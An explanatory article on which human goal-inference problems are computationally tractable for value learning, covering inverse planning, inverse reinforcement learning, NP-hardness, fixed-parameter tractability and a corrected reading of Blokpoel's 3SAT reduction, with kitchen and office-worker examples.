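# Which human preference inference problems are computationally tractable for value learning

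## What does it mean for inferring a person's goals to be computationally feasible?

Value learning is the task of having an AI system infer what people want from evidence about them, instead of giving it a fixed objective. The usual motive is that a superintelligent machine will act as its makers programmed it, and the program may fit their intentions poorly. Nate Soares stated this motive in a technical report whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most work on the problem infers what people want from their behaviour, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) observed in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

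Inferring a person's goals is computationally feasible if some algorithm, running on a computer that people can build, finds the answer in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Identifiability is the separate question of whether unlimited data and an infinitely fast computer would settle the answer. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, treats success at this as enough for safety only if the system has "as much compute and data as desired", which no real system has.

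### A boy in a kitchen

A mother hears her son's stomach rumble. He searches the kitchen, puts aside a sour apple, and keeps looking until he finds a candy bar, which he eats. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. This example comes from *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010), a master's thesis about a model of how people make such inferences.

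The model is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned into mathematics and tested on people watching figures move through mazes. It starts from a planner. Given a goal and an environment, a roughly rational person will tend to take the actions that reach the goal cheaply, with some allowance for error, and this yields a probability for each action under each goal. The observer then runs the planner in reverse with Bayes' rule:

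Pr(goals | actions, environment) ∝ Pr(actions | goals, environment) × Pr(goals | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last factor is the probability of the goals before anyone acted. Suppose a boy who only wants food would put a sour apple aside one time in ten, and a boy who wants something sweet would do so nine times in ten. If the mother thought the two goals equally probable beforehand, then once the boy rejects the apple, it is nine times as probable that he wants something sweet as that he only wants food.

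In Blokpoel's example, the boy's goal has two variables, the size of the hunger he wants to satisfy (big, medium or little) and whether he wants to eat something sweet. These combine into six possible goals. In Blokpoel's illustrative numbers, given what the mother saw, little hunger with a wish for something sweet has probability 0.6, big hunger without that wish has 0.3, and the other four goals share the remaining 0.1. The mother infers the first goal, which computer scientists call the most probable explanation, meaning the assignment of values to all the unobserved variables that is most likely given what she saw. Its probability is p, and 1−p, here 0.4, measures her uncertainty.

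In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task is instead to find a reward function for the same scene. This is a rule that assigns a number to each situation the boy might be in, or to each action he might take there, such that his behaviour earns the highest possible total reward, or nearly. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a sequence of choices, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. In IRL, everything but the rewards is known.

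| Problem | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | The environment, the observed actions, the possible goals with their prior probabilities, and a model of how goals lead to actions | The most probable combination of goals |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The states, the actions and their effects, and the observed behaviour | A reward function that makes the behaviour optimal or nearly optimal |
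| Value learning | Evidence about what people want, mostly their behaviour | A description of what they want that a machine can act on |

Complexity theorists can prove results about a problem only once its inputs and outputs are precisely defined. Inverse planning and IRL have such definitions, but value learning does not yet. Theorems about goal inference or IRL therefore apply to value learning only where a value learner has to solve one of those problems as part of its task.

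### Polynomial and exponential time

In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, an observer typically had three possible destinations to compare, and could score them all. When a person may want several things at once, the number of possible goals grows exponentially. With n possible wants, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ complete goals. Baker and colleagues remarked that inverse planning is significantly more difficult than planning, partly because the observer must search a potentially very large space of interpretations.

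An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size n, such as n². If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, the algorithm takes exponential time. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the running times compare as follows:

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.4 microseconds | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
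| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little with the exponential growth in the right-hand column. A machine a thousand times faster would let the observer consider only about ten more wants in the same time. This is why computer scientists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is feasible, even though a polynomial algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps would also be useless.

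The table shows only that listing every combination is slow. A cleverer method might avoid the list, as happens with many problems, and studying the algorithms tried so far can't rule that out. Computer scientists instead compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction efficiently translates one problem into another, so that a fast algorithm for the second would give a fast algorithm for the first. The second problem is then at least as hard as the first.

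An example in *Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003) can be restated with guards in a museum, where corridors join junctions and every junction has at least one corridor. Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether k guards, standing at junctions, can watch every corridor from one end or the other. Dominating Set is the problem of deciding whether k guards can stand so that every junction either has a guard or is next to one. Vertex Cover can be translated into Dominating Set by adding a new junction for each corridor and connecting it to both of that corridor's ends. If k guards watch every corridor in the old museum, each new junction has a guard next to it, and so does each old junction without a guard of its own. Conversely, suppose k guards suffice for the enlarged museum. Any guard on a new junction can move to one end of its corridor. Each new junction had a guard on it or next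 to it before the move, so every old corridor now has a guard at one end. A fast algorithm for Dominating Set would therefore also solve Vertex Cover fast.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Vertex Cover is NP-hard, so by the translation above Dominating Set is too. A polynomial-time algorithm for either would yield one for every problem in NP. P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, would then equal NP, which almost nobody expects. Goal inference can also be phrased as a yes-or-no problem by asking whether some combination of goals has probability at least q. A quick way to find the most probable combination would also answer that question quickly, so the search is hard if the question is.

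All this concerns the worst case, the longest time an algorithm takes on any input of a given size. An NP-hard problem may have a great many easy inputs. What hardness rules out, if P ≠ NP, is a single algorithm that is always correct and always fast. (Settling for an approximate answer is no automatic escape, since approximating the most probable explanation is itself NP-hard in several senses.)

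### Which part of the input causes the trouble?

NP-hardness is defined in terms of the total input size, n. But the difficulty of the mother's problem can also depend on how many wants she considers, how many actions she saw, and how clearly the evidence favours one answer. If only one of these makes the running time explode, and that one is small in real kitchens, the problem is feasible there. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed parameterized complexity theory in the 1990s to make this precise. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a fixed power of n. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast, but the exponent of n cannot depend on k.

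Vertex Cover has such an algorithm. Pick any corridor that nobody watches. One of its two ends must have a guard, so try each in turn, then pick another unwatched corridor and branch again. After k guards the search stops, which leaves at most 2ᵏ ways of finishing, each needing a pass over at most n² corridors. For Dominating Set this trick fails. An unguarded junction can have its guard at any neighbouring junction, of which there may be nearly n, so the search has up to n branches at every step and needs about nᵏ steps. With a thousand junctions and a billion steps a second:

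| k | 2ᵏ · n² | nᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 seconds | 12 days |
| 20 | 17 minutes | about 3 × 10⁴³ years |

So two NP-hard problems, one reducible to the other in a few lines, differ completely when k is small. Van Rooij cites a later algorithm for Vertex Cover that replaces 2ᵏ with 1.28ᵏ, which for k = 20 means a factor of about 140 instead of a million. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) stresses an equivalent description of fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when any input can be shrunk, in polynomial time, to a core whose size depends on k alone. In the museum, a junction with more than k corridors must have a guard, because otherwise all its neighbours would need one. Once those guards are posted, their junctions can be removed, along with any that no longer have a corridor. If k guards remain and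 more than k(k+1) junctions are left, the guards cannot cover every corridor.

The evidence that Dominating Set is not fixed-parameter tractable is conditional, as with NP-hardness. W[1] is a class of parameterized problems, and theorists believe that some of them are not fixed-parameter tractable, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1]. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in the class reduces to it by a translation in which the new parameter may depend on the old one but not on n. Dominating Set is W[1]-hard for k. NP-hardness alone would not rule out a fixed-parameter algorithm for k, but W[1]-hardness does if FPT ≠ W[1]. Sometimes there is a more direct proof. If a problem stays NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at, say, two, then keeping that parameter small cannot make the problem tractable unless P = NP.

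Real problems have several parameters, and one may restrict any combination of them. Wareham (2022), in *Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options for Learning from Demonstration (LfD)*, describes how to chart the results in what complexity theorists call an intractability map, with an entry for every set of parameters. Two rules fill in most of it:

- If a problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a set of parameters, it is tractable for every larger set that contains it. The algorithm can ignore the extra restrictions.
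- If a problem is fixed-parameter intractable for a set, it is intractable for every smaller set within it. An algorithm for the smaller set would, by the rule above, have worked for the larger one.

Wareham's illustration has four parameters, A to D, which form fifteen possible sets. Three theorems settle thirteen of them: intractability for {A, C, D} and for {B, C}, and tractability for {A, B}. The sets {B, D} and {B, C, D} remain open. The rules also show that the most useful theorems are hardness proofs that hold under many restrictions at once and algorithms that need few restrictions.

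### Bayesian networks and treewidth

For goal inference, one parameter describes the pattern of influences between variables. A Bayesian network is a drawing of that pattern together with the probabilities that go with it. Draw two circles side by side and label them Hunger and Sweet. Below them draw two more, Rejects apple and Eats candy bar, and run an arrow from each upper circle to each lower one. The arrows mean that what the boy wants affects what he does. Each upper circle carries a table with the prior probabilities of its values, and each lower circle a table with the probability of the action for every combination of wants. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete story about the kitchen. (The full model also has a circle for the state of the world at each moment.)

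Treewidth measures how far such a drawing is from being a tree. To find it, we join any two circles that have arrows to the same circle, here Hunger and Sweet, and then ignore the direction of the arrows. Next we sort the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and link the bags in a tree. Every variable must be in some bag, every pair of joined variables must share a bag, and a variable that is in two bags must also be in all the bags between them. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. In the kitchen example, two bags are enough, {Hunger, Sweet, Rejects apple} and {Hunger, Sweet, Eats candy bar}, so the treewidth is 2. If the boy had only one want, and it influenced three actions, the drawing would already be a tree and its treewidth would be 1. If ten wants all influenced one action, all eleven variables would be joined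 to one another and have to share a bag, so the treewidth would be at least 10.

Treewidth matters because an algorithm can work through the network one bag at a time. For each bag, it lists every combination of values in a table, records the best score for each, and passes on only the scores for the variables shared with the next bag. A bag of w+1 variables with g values each needs at most g to the power w+1 rows. The number of bags grows in proportion to the size of the network, so a long sequence of observed actions does not by itself make inference infeasible. Finding the most probable explanation is therefore feasible when treewidth is low and each variable has few values. The problem is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general, and Blokpoel proved that it remains NP-hard when inferring several simultaneous goals.

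### Explaining people and building machines

Cognitive scientists took up these tools to explain people. The psychological theories that interest them specify what the mind computes, as a function from inputs to outputs, but not how neurons compute it. Experiments seldom determine that function uniquely. Van Rooij's dissertation examined a further constraint, the Tractable Cognition thesis, which holds that minds are finite and so can compute only functions that are computable with realistic resources. Earlier authors, including Marcello Frixione, had taken "realistic" to mean polynomial time. Van Rooij thought this too strict, because it would reject true theories whose hard part is always small in practice, and proposed instead to require fixed-parameter tractability for parameters that are in fact small. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) presented the argument in a journal,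 and *Cognition and Intractability* (2019), by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, is a textbook on the method.

Van Rooij conceded that under the looser reading, "small" has no formal definition. But without the requirement that parameters be small, the thesis would exclude no problem in NP, because every such problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the length of the whole input. How large a parameter can be before the problem becomes infeasible depends on the function f, and how large it is in real situations has to be determined by observation.

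Suppose people infer goals by finding the most probable combination in any given network. If that problem is NP-hard, nothing, including a brain, can solve it quickly on all inputs. People often infer goals within moments, so they are not computing that function over its full range, and the model as stated is wrong. This argument applies only to a model that claims to cover every network. Nobody has shown that people infer goals quickly in every situation a network could encode, and they may well fail in the awkward ones. The proof therefore counts against the unrestricted model but does not rule out inverse planning in general. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, accordingly treated the mismatch between a hard model and quick human inference as information about how to improve the model.

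Other common reactions are less convincing. Some psychologists drop the whole framework. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, for instance, rejected logic as a model of everyday reasoning because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard, but the Bayesian inference they preferred is NP-hard too. Van Rooij's 2018 lecture *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* lists fifteen purportedly intractable models, from analogy to vision, so changing frameworks is unlikely to help much. Another reaction is to keep the model and suppose that the brain uses a shortcut. But a shortcut that gives different answers from the model computes a different function, and that function is then the theory to state and test. Van Rooij recommends finding the parameters that make the model intractable, restricting it to small values of them, and then checking that the restriction holds in daily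 life and that people's performance breaks down in the laboratory when it does not. The evidence from such tests is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review chapter, reports several cases where the fixed-parameter version of the thesis holds up and the polynomial one fails, but also a case of social reasoning in which the difficulty people experienced did not match the computational difficulty.

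An engineer cannot argue this way, because the psychologist reasons backwards from the mother's quick and mostly correct guess, and nobody has yet built a machine whose success at learning human values needs explaining. For the engineer, a hardness proof is a reason to narrow the specification or accept some errors or delays, rather than a refutation, because no algorithm will be fast and correct on every input the specification allows. Wareham, who writes for engineers, points out that heuristics solve many NP-hard machine learning tasks very well, apparently because real data obey restrictions that the worst case ignores. A designer can then use the map of parameters to check whether the restrictions that hold for the data at hand allow a reliable fast algorithm. Besold and Robere recommended that models in AI always be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice,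 because computers are finite too. That is a sensible design rule, but it isn't supported by observed human success, as the psychological thesis is.

A psychologist who proposes that observers consider only a few wants is making a claim about observers, which can be true even if the people they watch want far more. But an engineer who builds the same limit into a machine makes the machine faster whether or not the limit fits the people it watches. Similarly, a mother who considers only hunger and a sweet tooth will quickly reach an answer, but she will never discover that the boy was also looking for something to give the dog.

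## Why does inferring several goals at once become infeasible?

In Blokpoel's example, the mother could consider goals beyond her son's hunger and desire for something sweet. He might also want to see how many candy bars are left, bring one back for her, or pretend he did not hear her ask him to clean his room. Each additional goal doubles the number of combinations of goals she has to compare, but this growth alone does not make the inference infeasible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model can handle vastly more possibilities if the person pursues one goal at a time, but inference becomes difficult when several goals jointly determine each action.

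### Inverse planning in a maze

Baker and colleagues applied their model to an agent moving around a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The state consists of the agent's position, the walls and the possible destinations. At each step the agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall doesn't block. The penalty is 1 for a straight step, √2 for a diagonal step and 1 for staying put, and penalties stop once the agent reaches its goal. A perfectly rational agent would therefore take the shortest path.

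Real agents make detours, so the model also gives worse actions some probability:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is minus the expected total cost of taking this action and then continuing towards the goal. The noise parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. Suppose one step leads to a total cost of 5 and another to a total cost of 6. The agent is 7.4 times as likely to take the lower-cost step if β is 2, but only 1.6 times as likely if β is 0.5. If β is 0, it chooses at random. For each possible goal, the observer multiplies these probabilities along the path she has seen, then applies Bayes' rule.

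Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model, each with different assumptions about the agent's goals. In M1, the agent has one fixed goal. In M2, it can switch to another goal after any action, with a probability γ that may be small or large. In M3, there is a probability κ that it has a subgoal to visit on the way. They also tested a simple rule, H, which uses only the agent's last move and takes the goal to be whatever the agent just moved towards.

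In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of an agent heading for one of three marked destinations, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. The 99 animations varied the position of C, the wall, the path and the moment of the pause. In the most informative cases, the agent had walked around the wall although it could have taken a shortcut to B through the gap. Its latest steps were equally good for A and B, but the participants rated A nearly twice as likely. M1, M2 and M3 reproduced this, while H rated A and B about equally. If the agent then turned towards B, the participants switched to B at once. M1 still rated A more likely because it assumes one fixed goal, and an agent with one fixed goal could only have made that turn by accident.

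The second experiment showed 16 people a longer stretch of the path and asked which destination the agent had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four journeys to the same destination and then predicted which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting point. When the agent had made a clear detour through the same square on every earlier journey, people expected another detour. The table gives the average correlation between each version's predictions and people's ratings, calculated on ratings that Baker and colleagues did not use to fit the parameters.

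| What people judged | M1: fixed goal | M2: changing goal | M3: subgoals | H: last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

No version matches people's judgments best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers also use Bayesian reasoning to choose which kind of goal to look for. In each experiment, the version that matched people's judgments best also made the agents' movements most probable. H does almost as well as M2 in the first two experiments, so most of the evidence for full inverse planning comes from the gap trials and the third experiment. All the evidence comes from simple mazes, and Baker and colleagues call their versions "much too simple to capture the full range of goals" that people attribute to one another. No participant had to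 infer two goals that an agent was pursuing at the same time.

### Why one goal at a time is easy

To compare goals, an observer must first work out how the agent would pursue each one. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), solves a separate planning problem for each goal by updating the expected cost of every square until the values settle, so three destinations require three plans. In the third experiment, any square could be a goal or a subgoal, but this still takes at most 136 plans because a journey through a subgoal is two simple journeys in a row. Baker expected this method to fail in real settings, where there may be too many goals to list. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), later advances have made inference over fixed sets of goals tractable, but large or infinite sets remain a challenge.

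Once the observer has the plans, she can find a fixed goal by scoring each candidate. She can also infer a changing goal without listing every possible sequence of goals. If the agent can switch between three destinations after every step, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences over 100 steps, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. For each destination, the observer keeps only the best sequence so far that ends there. At the next step, she considers the three ways of arriving at each of the three destinations, nine in all, and again keeps the best for each. A hundred steps take about 900 comparisons. She can safely discard the other sequences because each goal directly influences only the action at that step and the next goal.

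Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010) proved that all three versions are tractable, in the supplementary material for a conference paper with the same title as Blokpoel's thesis. They grouped each network's variables into bags, as in the definition of treewidth. For M1, each bag holds four variables: the goal, one action, and the states before and after that action. Each M2 bag holds five, since it includes both the current goal and the next one, and each M3 bag holds six, since it also includes the overall goal. The supplement gives these bag sizes as bounds on the treewidths. The usual definition subtracts one, which gives 3, 4 and 5, the figures in Blokpoel's thesis. The proof works with either set of bounds because the bags stay the same size however long the observer watches.

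This result cannot be extended to several goals by combining them into a single variable with one value for every combination, because the input would grow exponentially with the number of goals. Twenty goals that may each be present or absent would need more than a million values, and the observer would need the probability of each action under every one of them. Her inference would be fast relative to the size of the input only because the input had become enormous. Blokpoel rejected this encoding because it is psychologically unrealistic and because complexity analysis does not allow encodings that grow exponentially.

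### Turning a logic puzzle into a person with several goals

Blokpoel and colleagues instead gave the network several goal variables, any of which may influence any action. The observer sees every state and action and knows all the probabilities. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that the general problem is NP-hard, but special cases can be easy, as the three maze models are, so his proof left open whether goal inference is hard too. Blokpoel and colleagues proved that inferring several goals is NP-hard by a reduction from 3SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-hard.

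The input to 3SAT is a formula such as this one, which Blokpoel and colleagues use as their example:

(G1 or not G2 or not G3) and (G3 or G4 or not G5)

Each bracket is a clause with at most three conditions. The puzzle is to decide whether one can set every variable to true or false so that at least one condition in each clause holds.

The same formula can describe two of an office worker's evenings. He may want to please his boss (G1), save money (G2), get more sleep (G3), finish writing a novel (G4), or meet new people (G5), in any combination. On Monday he goes to an office dinner if he wants to please his boss, does not want to save money, or does not want more sleep. On Tuesday he turns down a party if he wants more sleep, wants to finish the novel, or does not want to meet new people. A colleague who sees him do both tries to work out which of the five goals he has.

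The reduction builds this situation from the formula, and it works in the same way for a formula of any length:

1. For each variable in the formula, create a goal variable that is true or false, with both values equally probable beforehand.
2. For each clause, create an action variable. It is true with probability 1 if the goals satisfy the clause, and with probability 0 if they do not. The office worker skips the dinner only if G1 is false and G2 and G3 are both true.
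3. Connect the actions through a chain of states. The first state is true, and each later state is true only if the previous state and the action taken there are both true. The last state is therefore true only if the goals satisfy every clause.
4. Tell the observer that every state and every action was true.
5. Ask her for the most probable combination of goals.

Only a combination of goals that satisfies every clause of the formula could have produced what the observer saw, so finding the most probable goals also solves the satisfiability problem. Translating the formula into a goal inference problem is quick because it takes only one goal variable for each variable in the formula, and one action and one state for each clause.

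The shortcut for changing goals does not work here. After Monday, the observer cannot keep only the best combination so far, because wanting more sleep counts against the dinner but would explain Tuesday's refusal. With two clauses, she only has to keep one option in which he wants more sleep and one in which he does not. But in a formula with hundreds of clauses, each clause may share variables with many others. She might then have to keep a separate option for every combination of dozens of wants, and the number of options doubles with each want she cannot yet settle.

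### Does the proof hold up?

The supplement contains a mistake at the central step. Blokpoel and colleagues write that, given the observations, a combination of goals has probability 1 if it satisfies every clause and 0 if it does not. But 1 is the probability of the observations given the goals, and the probability of the goals given the observations is usually much smaller. The office worker's five wants have 32 combinations. Monday's dinner rules out four, and Tuesday's refusal rules out four others. The remaining 24 explain his behaviour equally well, so each has a posterior probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. A satisfying combination has posterior probability 1 only if no other combination satisfies the formula. If the formula has no solution, the observed behaviour is impossible, and the posterior probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

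The argument still holds if the question is about joint probability, the probability that the person has these goals and also acts as observed. A combination of goals has a joint probability of 1/2^|G| (1/32 for the office worker) if it satisfies every clause, and zero otherwise. So some combination has a joint probability above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard.

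Finding the most probable combination of goals is then also NP-hard. The observer converts joint probabilities to posterior ones by dividing them all by the same total, so the same combination remains the most probable. Anyone with a fast algorithm for finding that combination could run it on the translated formula and check whether the goals it returns satisfy every clause. If they do not, no combination does.

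Using joint probabilities also fixes a problem in the step from the yes-or-no question to the search. For that step, Blokpoel and colleagues assume that one can quickly compute the posterior probability of a given combination. But getting the figure of 1/24 required counting all the solutions, and counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any. Computing the joint probability of one combination only requires multiplying a few numbers from the tables.

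The size of those tables is a further problem. In the drawing of the model, every action depends on every goal, and Blokpoel and colleagues cancel the dependencies they do not need by giving an action the same probability whatever the value of the irrelevant goal. Taken literally, this means each action would need a table with a row for every combination of goals. Writing out the tables would take exponential time, so the reduction would no longer be efficient. Removing the unneeded arrows from the network solves this, because each table then covers at most eight combinations of goals. The supplement's general framework allows the removal, since it requires only that each action depend on at least one goal.

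The tables may look arbitrary, but they can describe the roughly rational person that inverse planning assumes. Suppose the dinner is worth 1.5 points more to the office worker than an evening at home, wanting to please his boss adds a point, and wanting to save money and wanting more sleep each subtract one. He gains by going in every case except the one the clause excludes, where he would lose half a point. Any other clause can likewise be represented as a choice that someone makes by adding up pros and cons.

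The problem is also hard when behaviour is not perfectly predictable. If each action has probability 0.9 when the goals satisfy its clause and 0.1 when they do not, then goals that satisfy every clause make the observed behaviour at least nine times as probable as goals that violate one. The most probable goals will therefore still solve the puzzle whenever it has a solution.

The observer could compute only the probability of each want rather than find a complete combination, which would be closer to the ratings that people gave in the mazes. The office worker's two choices raise the probability that he wants to please his boss from 0.5 to 14/24, or about 0.58. But computing these probabilities is no easier in general, because an observer with a fast method for it could also use it to find a complete combination. She could set the first want to a value that is still possible, then set the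 second given the first, and continue until she had solved the whole formula.

### Hard networks and ordinary evenings

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can quickly find the most probable goals in every network of this kind. This is true whether a person or a machine is inferring the goals, and even if every goal, action and state has only two possible values and the goals never change. Better recordings of behaviour or a more accurate psychological model would not remove the difficulty, because the observer in the proof already sees everything the person does and knows exactly how each goal affects each action.

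Everyday cases may still be easy. The office worker's case is easy because both clauses hold if he wants to please his boss and finish his novel, whatever else he wants. Even a random guess would satisfy both clauses three times out of four. Hard formulas have many clauses that share variables, so a change that satisfies one clause often breaks another. A person whose behaviour matched such a formula would have many wants that affect overlapping sets of actions, and few actions that reveal any one want by itself. Ordinary behaviour is often more revealing. If the office worker went to bed at nine on Wednesday, and he would only do that if he wanted more sleep, his colleague could fix G3 as true. That would explain Tuesday's refusal, and she would only have to work out whether he went to Monday's dinner to please his boss or because he does not mind spending money.

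## Which restrictions make goal inference feasible?

The office worker's colleague was lucky to see him go to bed at nine. A guarantee that inference is feasible needs a restriction that every case of some kind meets, and an algorithm that exploits it. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, examined five quantities that might be small: the number of observed actions |A|, the number of actions available at each step a, the number of goal variables |G|, the number of values each can take g, and the distance of the best answer from certainty, 1−p. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, list the results:

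| What stays small | Fixed-parameter tractable? | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions and goal variables | No | Values per goal variable |
| Observed actions, available actions and values per goal variable | No | Goal variables |
| Goal variables and values per goal variable | Yes | Observed and available actions |
| 1−p and values per goal variable | Yes | Goal variables, observed and available actions |
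| 1−p alone | Left open | Everything else |

The first four rows and the two rules for intractability maps settle 23 of the 31 possible parameter sets. The other eight are those that contain 1−p but not g.

These results seem to contradict the 2010 supplement, in which Blokpoel and colleagues reported that a small |G| was enough by itself, as was a small 1−p. But the supplement assumes throughout that no variable has more than a fixed number of values. That assumption already bounds g, so the 2010 result for |G| is the same as the later result for |G| and g.

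### Few goals, each with few values

If there are few combinations of goals, the observer can simply score them all and keep the best. There are at most g to the power |G| combinations. At a billion a second, checking them would take:

| Goal variables | Values of each | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 32 nanoseconds |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1 millisecond |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
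| 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |

The times ignore the work of scoring each combination against the record, which grows only in proportion to the record's length.

This method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of goal variables. The probability tables list every value, so g cannot exceed the size of the input, n. Five goal variables therefore have at most n⁵ combinations of values, and twenty have at most n²⁰. But the exponent rises with |G|, as it does with the number of guards in Dominating Set, so this is not a fixed-parameter algorithm for |G|. It becomes one if no goal variable has more than ten values, because the number of combinations is then at most 10 to the power |G|, which does not depend on n.

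A cleverer method is unlikely to make inference feasible when there are few goals but each has many possible values. Suppose the office worker is planning a dinner for five and has one of his firm's 1,000 employees in mind for each chair. For each pair of chairs, he writes a card to introduce the two people if they do not know each other. His colleague knows who knows whom, sees that he writes no cards, and tries to infer the guest list. She has five goal variables to infer from ten observed actions, each with two options (a card or no card). Any guest list that fits what she sees must name five employees who all know one another.

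Clique, the problem of finding k mutual acquaintances in a large group, is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter. A dinner for k guests involves k goal variables and k(k−1)/2 observed actions. All the parameters in the first row of the table of results are therefore small whenever k is, and a fixed-parameter algorithm for them would also give one for Clique. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, proved a related result about computing probabilities in Bayesian networks. With the number of variables as the parameter, that problem is complete for a class that relates to W[1] as the counting-like class PP relates to NP. Having few variables therefore does not guarantee fast inference if those variables have many values.

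The dinner example is contrived, but the same difficulty arises when a person wants only a few things out of a long list. If the colleague knows that he wants exactly three things from a list of 100, she can easily check all 161,700 possibilities. If he wants ten things from a list of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possibilities, and checking a billion a second would take about eight million years. In the model's terms, he has ten goal variables, each of which can take any of 1,000 values. Knowing that people pursue few goals at a time keeps the search manageable only if the observer can also keep the list of possible goals short.

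### When the best answer is probable

The second route to tractability works even with many goals. This is because the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to at most 1, so only a few answers can be probable.

Suppose the colleague considers 20 possible wants and thinks beforehand that he has each one independently with probability 0.05. The probability that he has none is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The probability that he has one particular want and no other is about 0.019, and for a particular pair it is about 0.001. She looks for a combination whose joint probability with his behaviour is above a threshold q. She goes through the wants one by one, multiplying the probabilities, and drops a partial combination once its product is no longer above q. Every further factor is at most 1, so the product cannot rise above q again. With q at 0.01, she has to compare only 21 of the 1,048,576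 combinations with his behaviour: the one with no wants and the 20 with a single want. If none of them has a high enough joint probability, she lowers the threshold. At 0.0009, she also considers the 190 pairs.

Bodlaender, van den Eijkhof and van der Gaag (2002), in *On the Complexity of the MPA Problem in Probabilistic Networks*, gave an algorithm that exploits this. According to Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, it decides whether any combination has a probability above q in a time proportional to

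2^(log q / log(1−q)) × n

where n is the number of variables. For two-valued variables, the exponent comes from counting forks in the search. The observer has to follow both values of a variable only if each has a probability above q given her choices so far, and then neither can have a probability above 1−q. After d forks the product is at most (1−q)ᵈ. It must stay above q, so no path has more than log q / log(1−q) forks.

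This bound rises steeply as q falls, but it is far too pessimistic. Partial combinations that assign different values to the same variables exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. At any stage, fewer than 1/q of them can have a probability above q.

| q | Factor in the published bound | Partial combinations that can survive at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | fewer than 2 |
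| 0.1 | about 3.8 million | fewer than 10 |
| 0.01 | about 8.6 × 10¹³⁷ | fewer than 100 |

The published bound implies that the method would be useless at q = 0.01, but a computer could run it at q = 0.000001 according to the simpler count.

The q in these results is a joint probability, which makes the restriction much stronger than it looks. In Blokpoel's kitchen, the mother's best answer had a probability of 0.6 given what she saw. If the boy had only a 1% chance of doing exactly what he did, the joint probability of that answer would be 0.006. A joint probability can never exceed the prior probability of the goals, so for it to reach 0.1, the observer must have given that exact combination at least a 10% chance before she saw anything. The method therefore works for people whose wants were fairly predictable to begin with. If the observer has no idea about 20 yes-or-no wants, every combination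 has a joint probability of at most one in 1,048,576, and the limit of 1/q no longer excludes anything.

In 2010, Blokpoel and colleagues applied the result to goal inference, reasoning that goal inference is a special case of finding the most probable explanation. But they define the problem in terms of the posterior probability. Zeppi and Blokpoel similarly link a low 1−p to unambiguous behaviour. The argument fails for posterior probabilities. Suppose the office worker's choices correspond to a formula with exactly one solution. Only one combination of wants is then compatible with what his colleague saw, so its posterior probability is 1 and 1−p is zero, but she still has to work to find it.

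This is hard in the technical sense too. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast algorithm for solving formulas with exactly one solution would yield a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which is about as implausible as P = NP. Evidence can therefore be enough to prove what someone wants even when no observer can feasibly work it out. Unambiguous behaviour makes inference easy if each action reveals a single want, as the early bedtime did, but not if the wants become certain only when all the actions are considered together.

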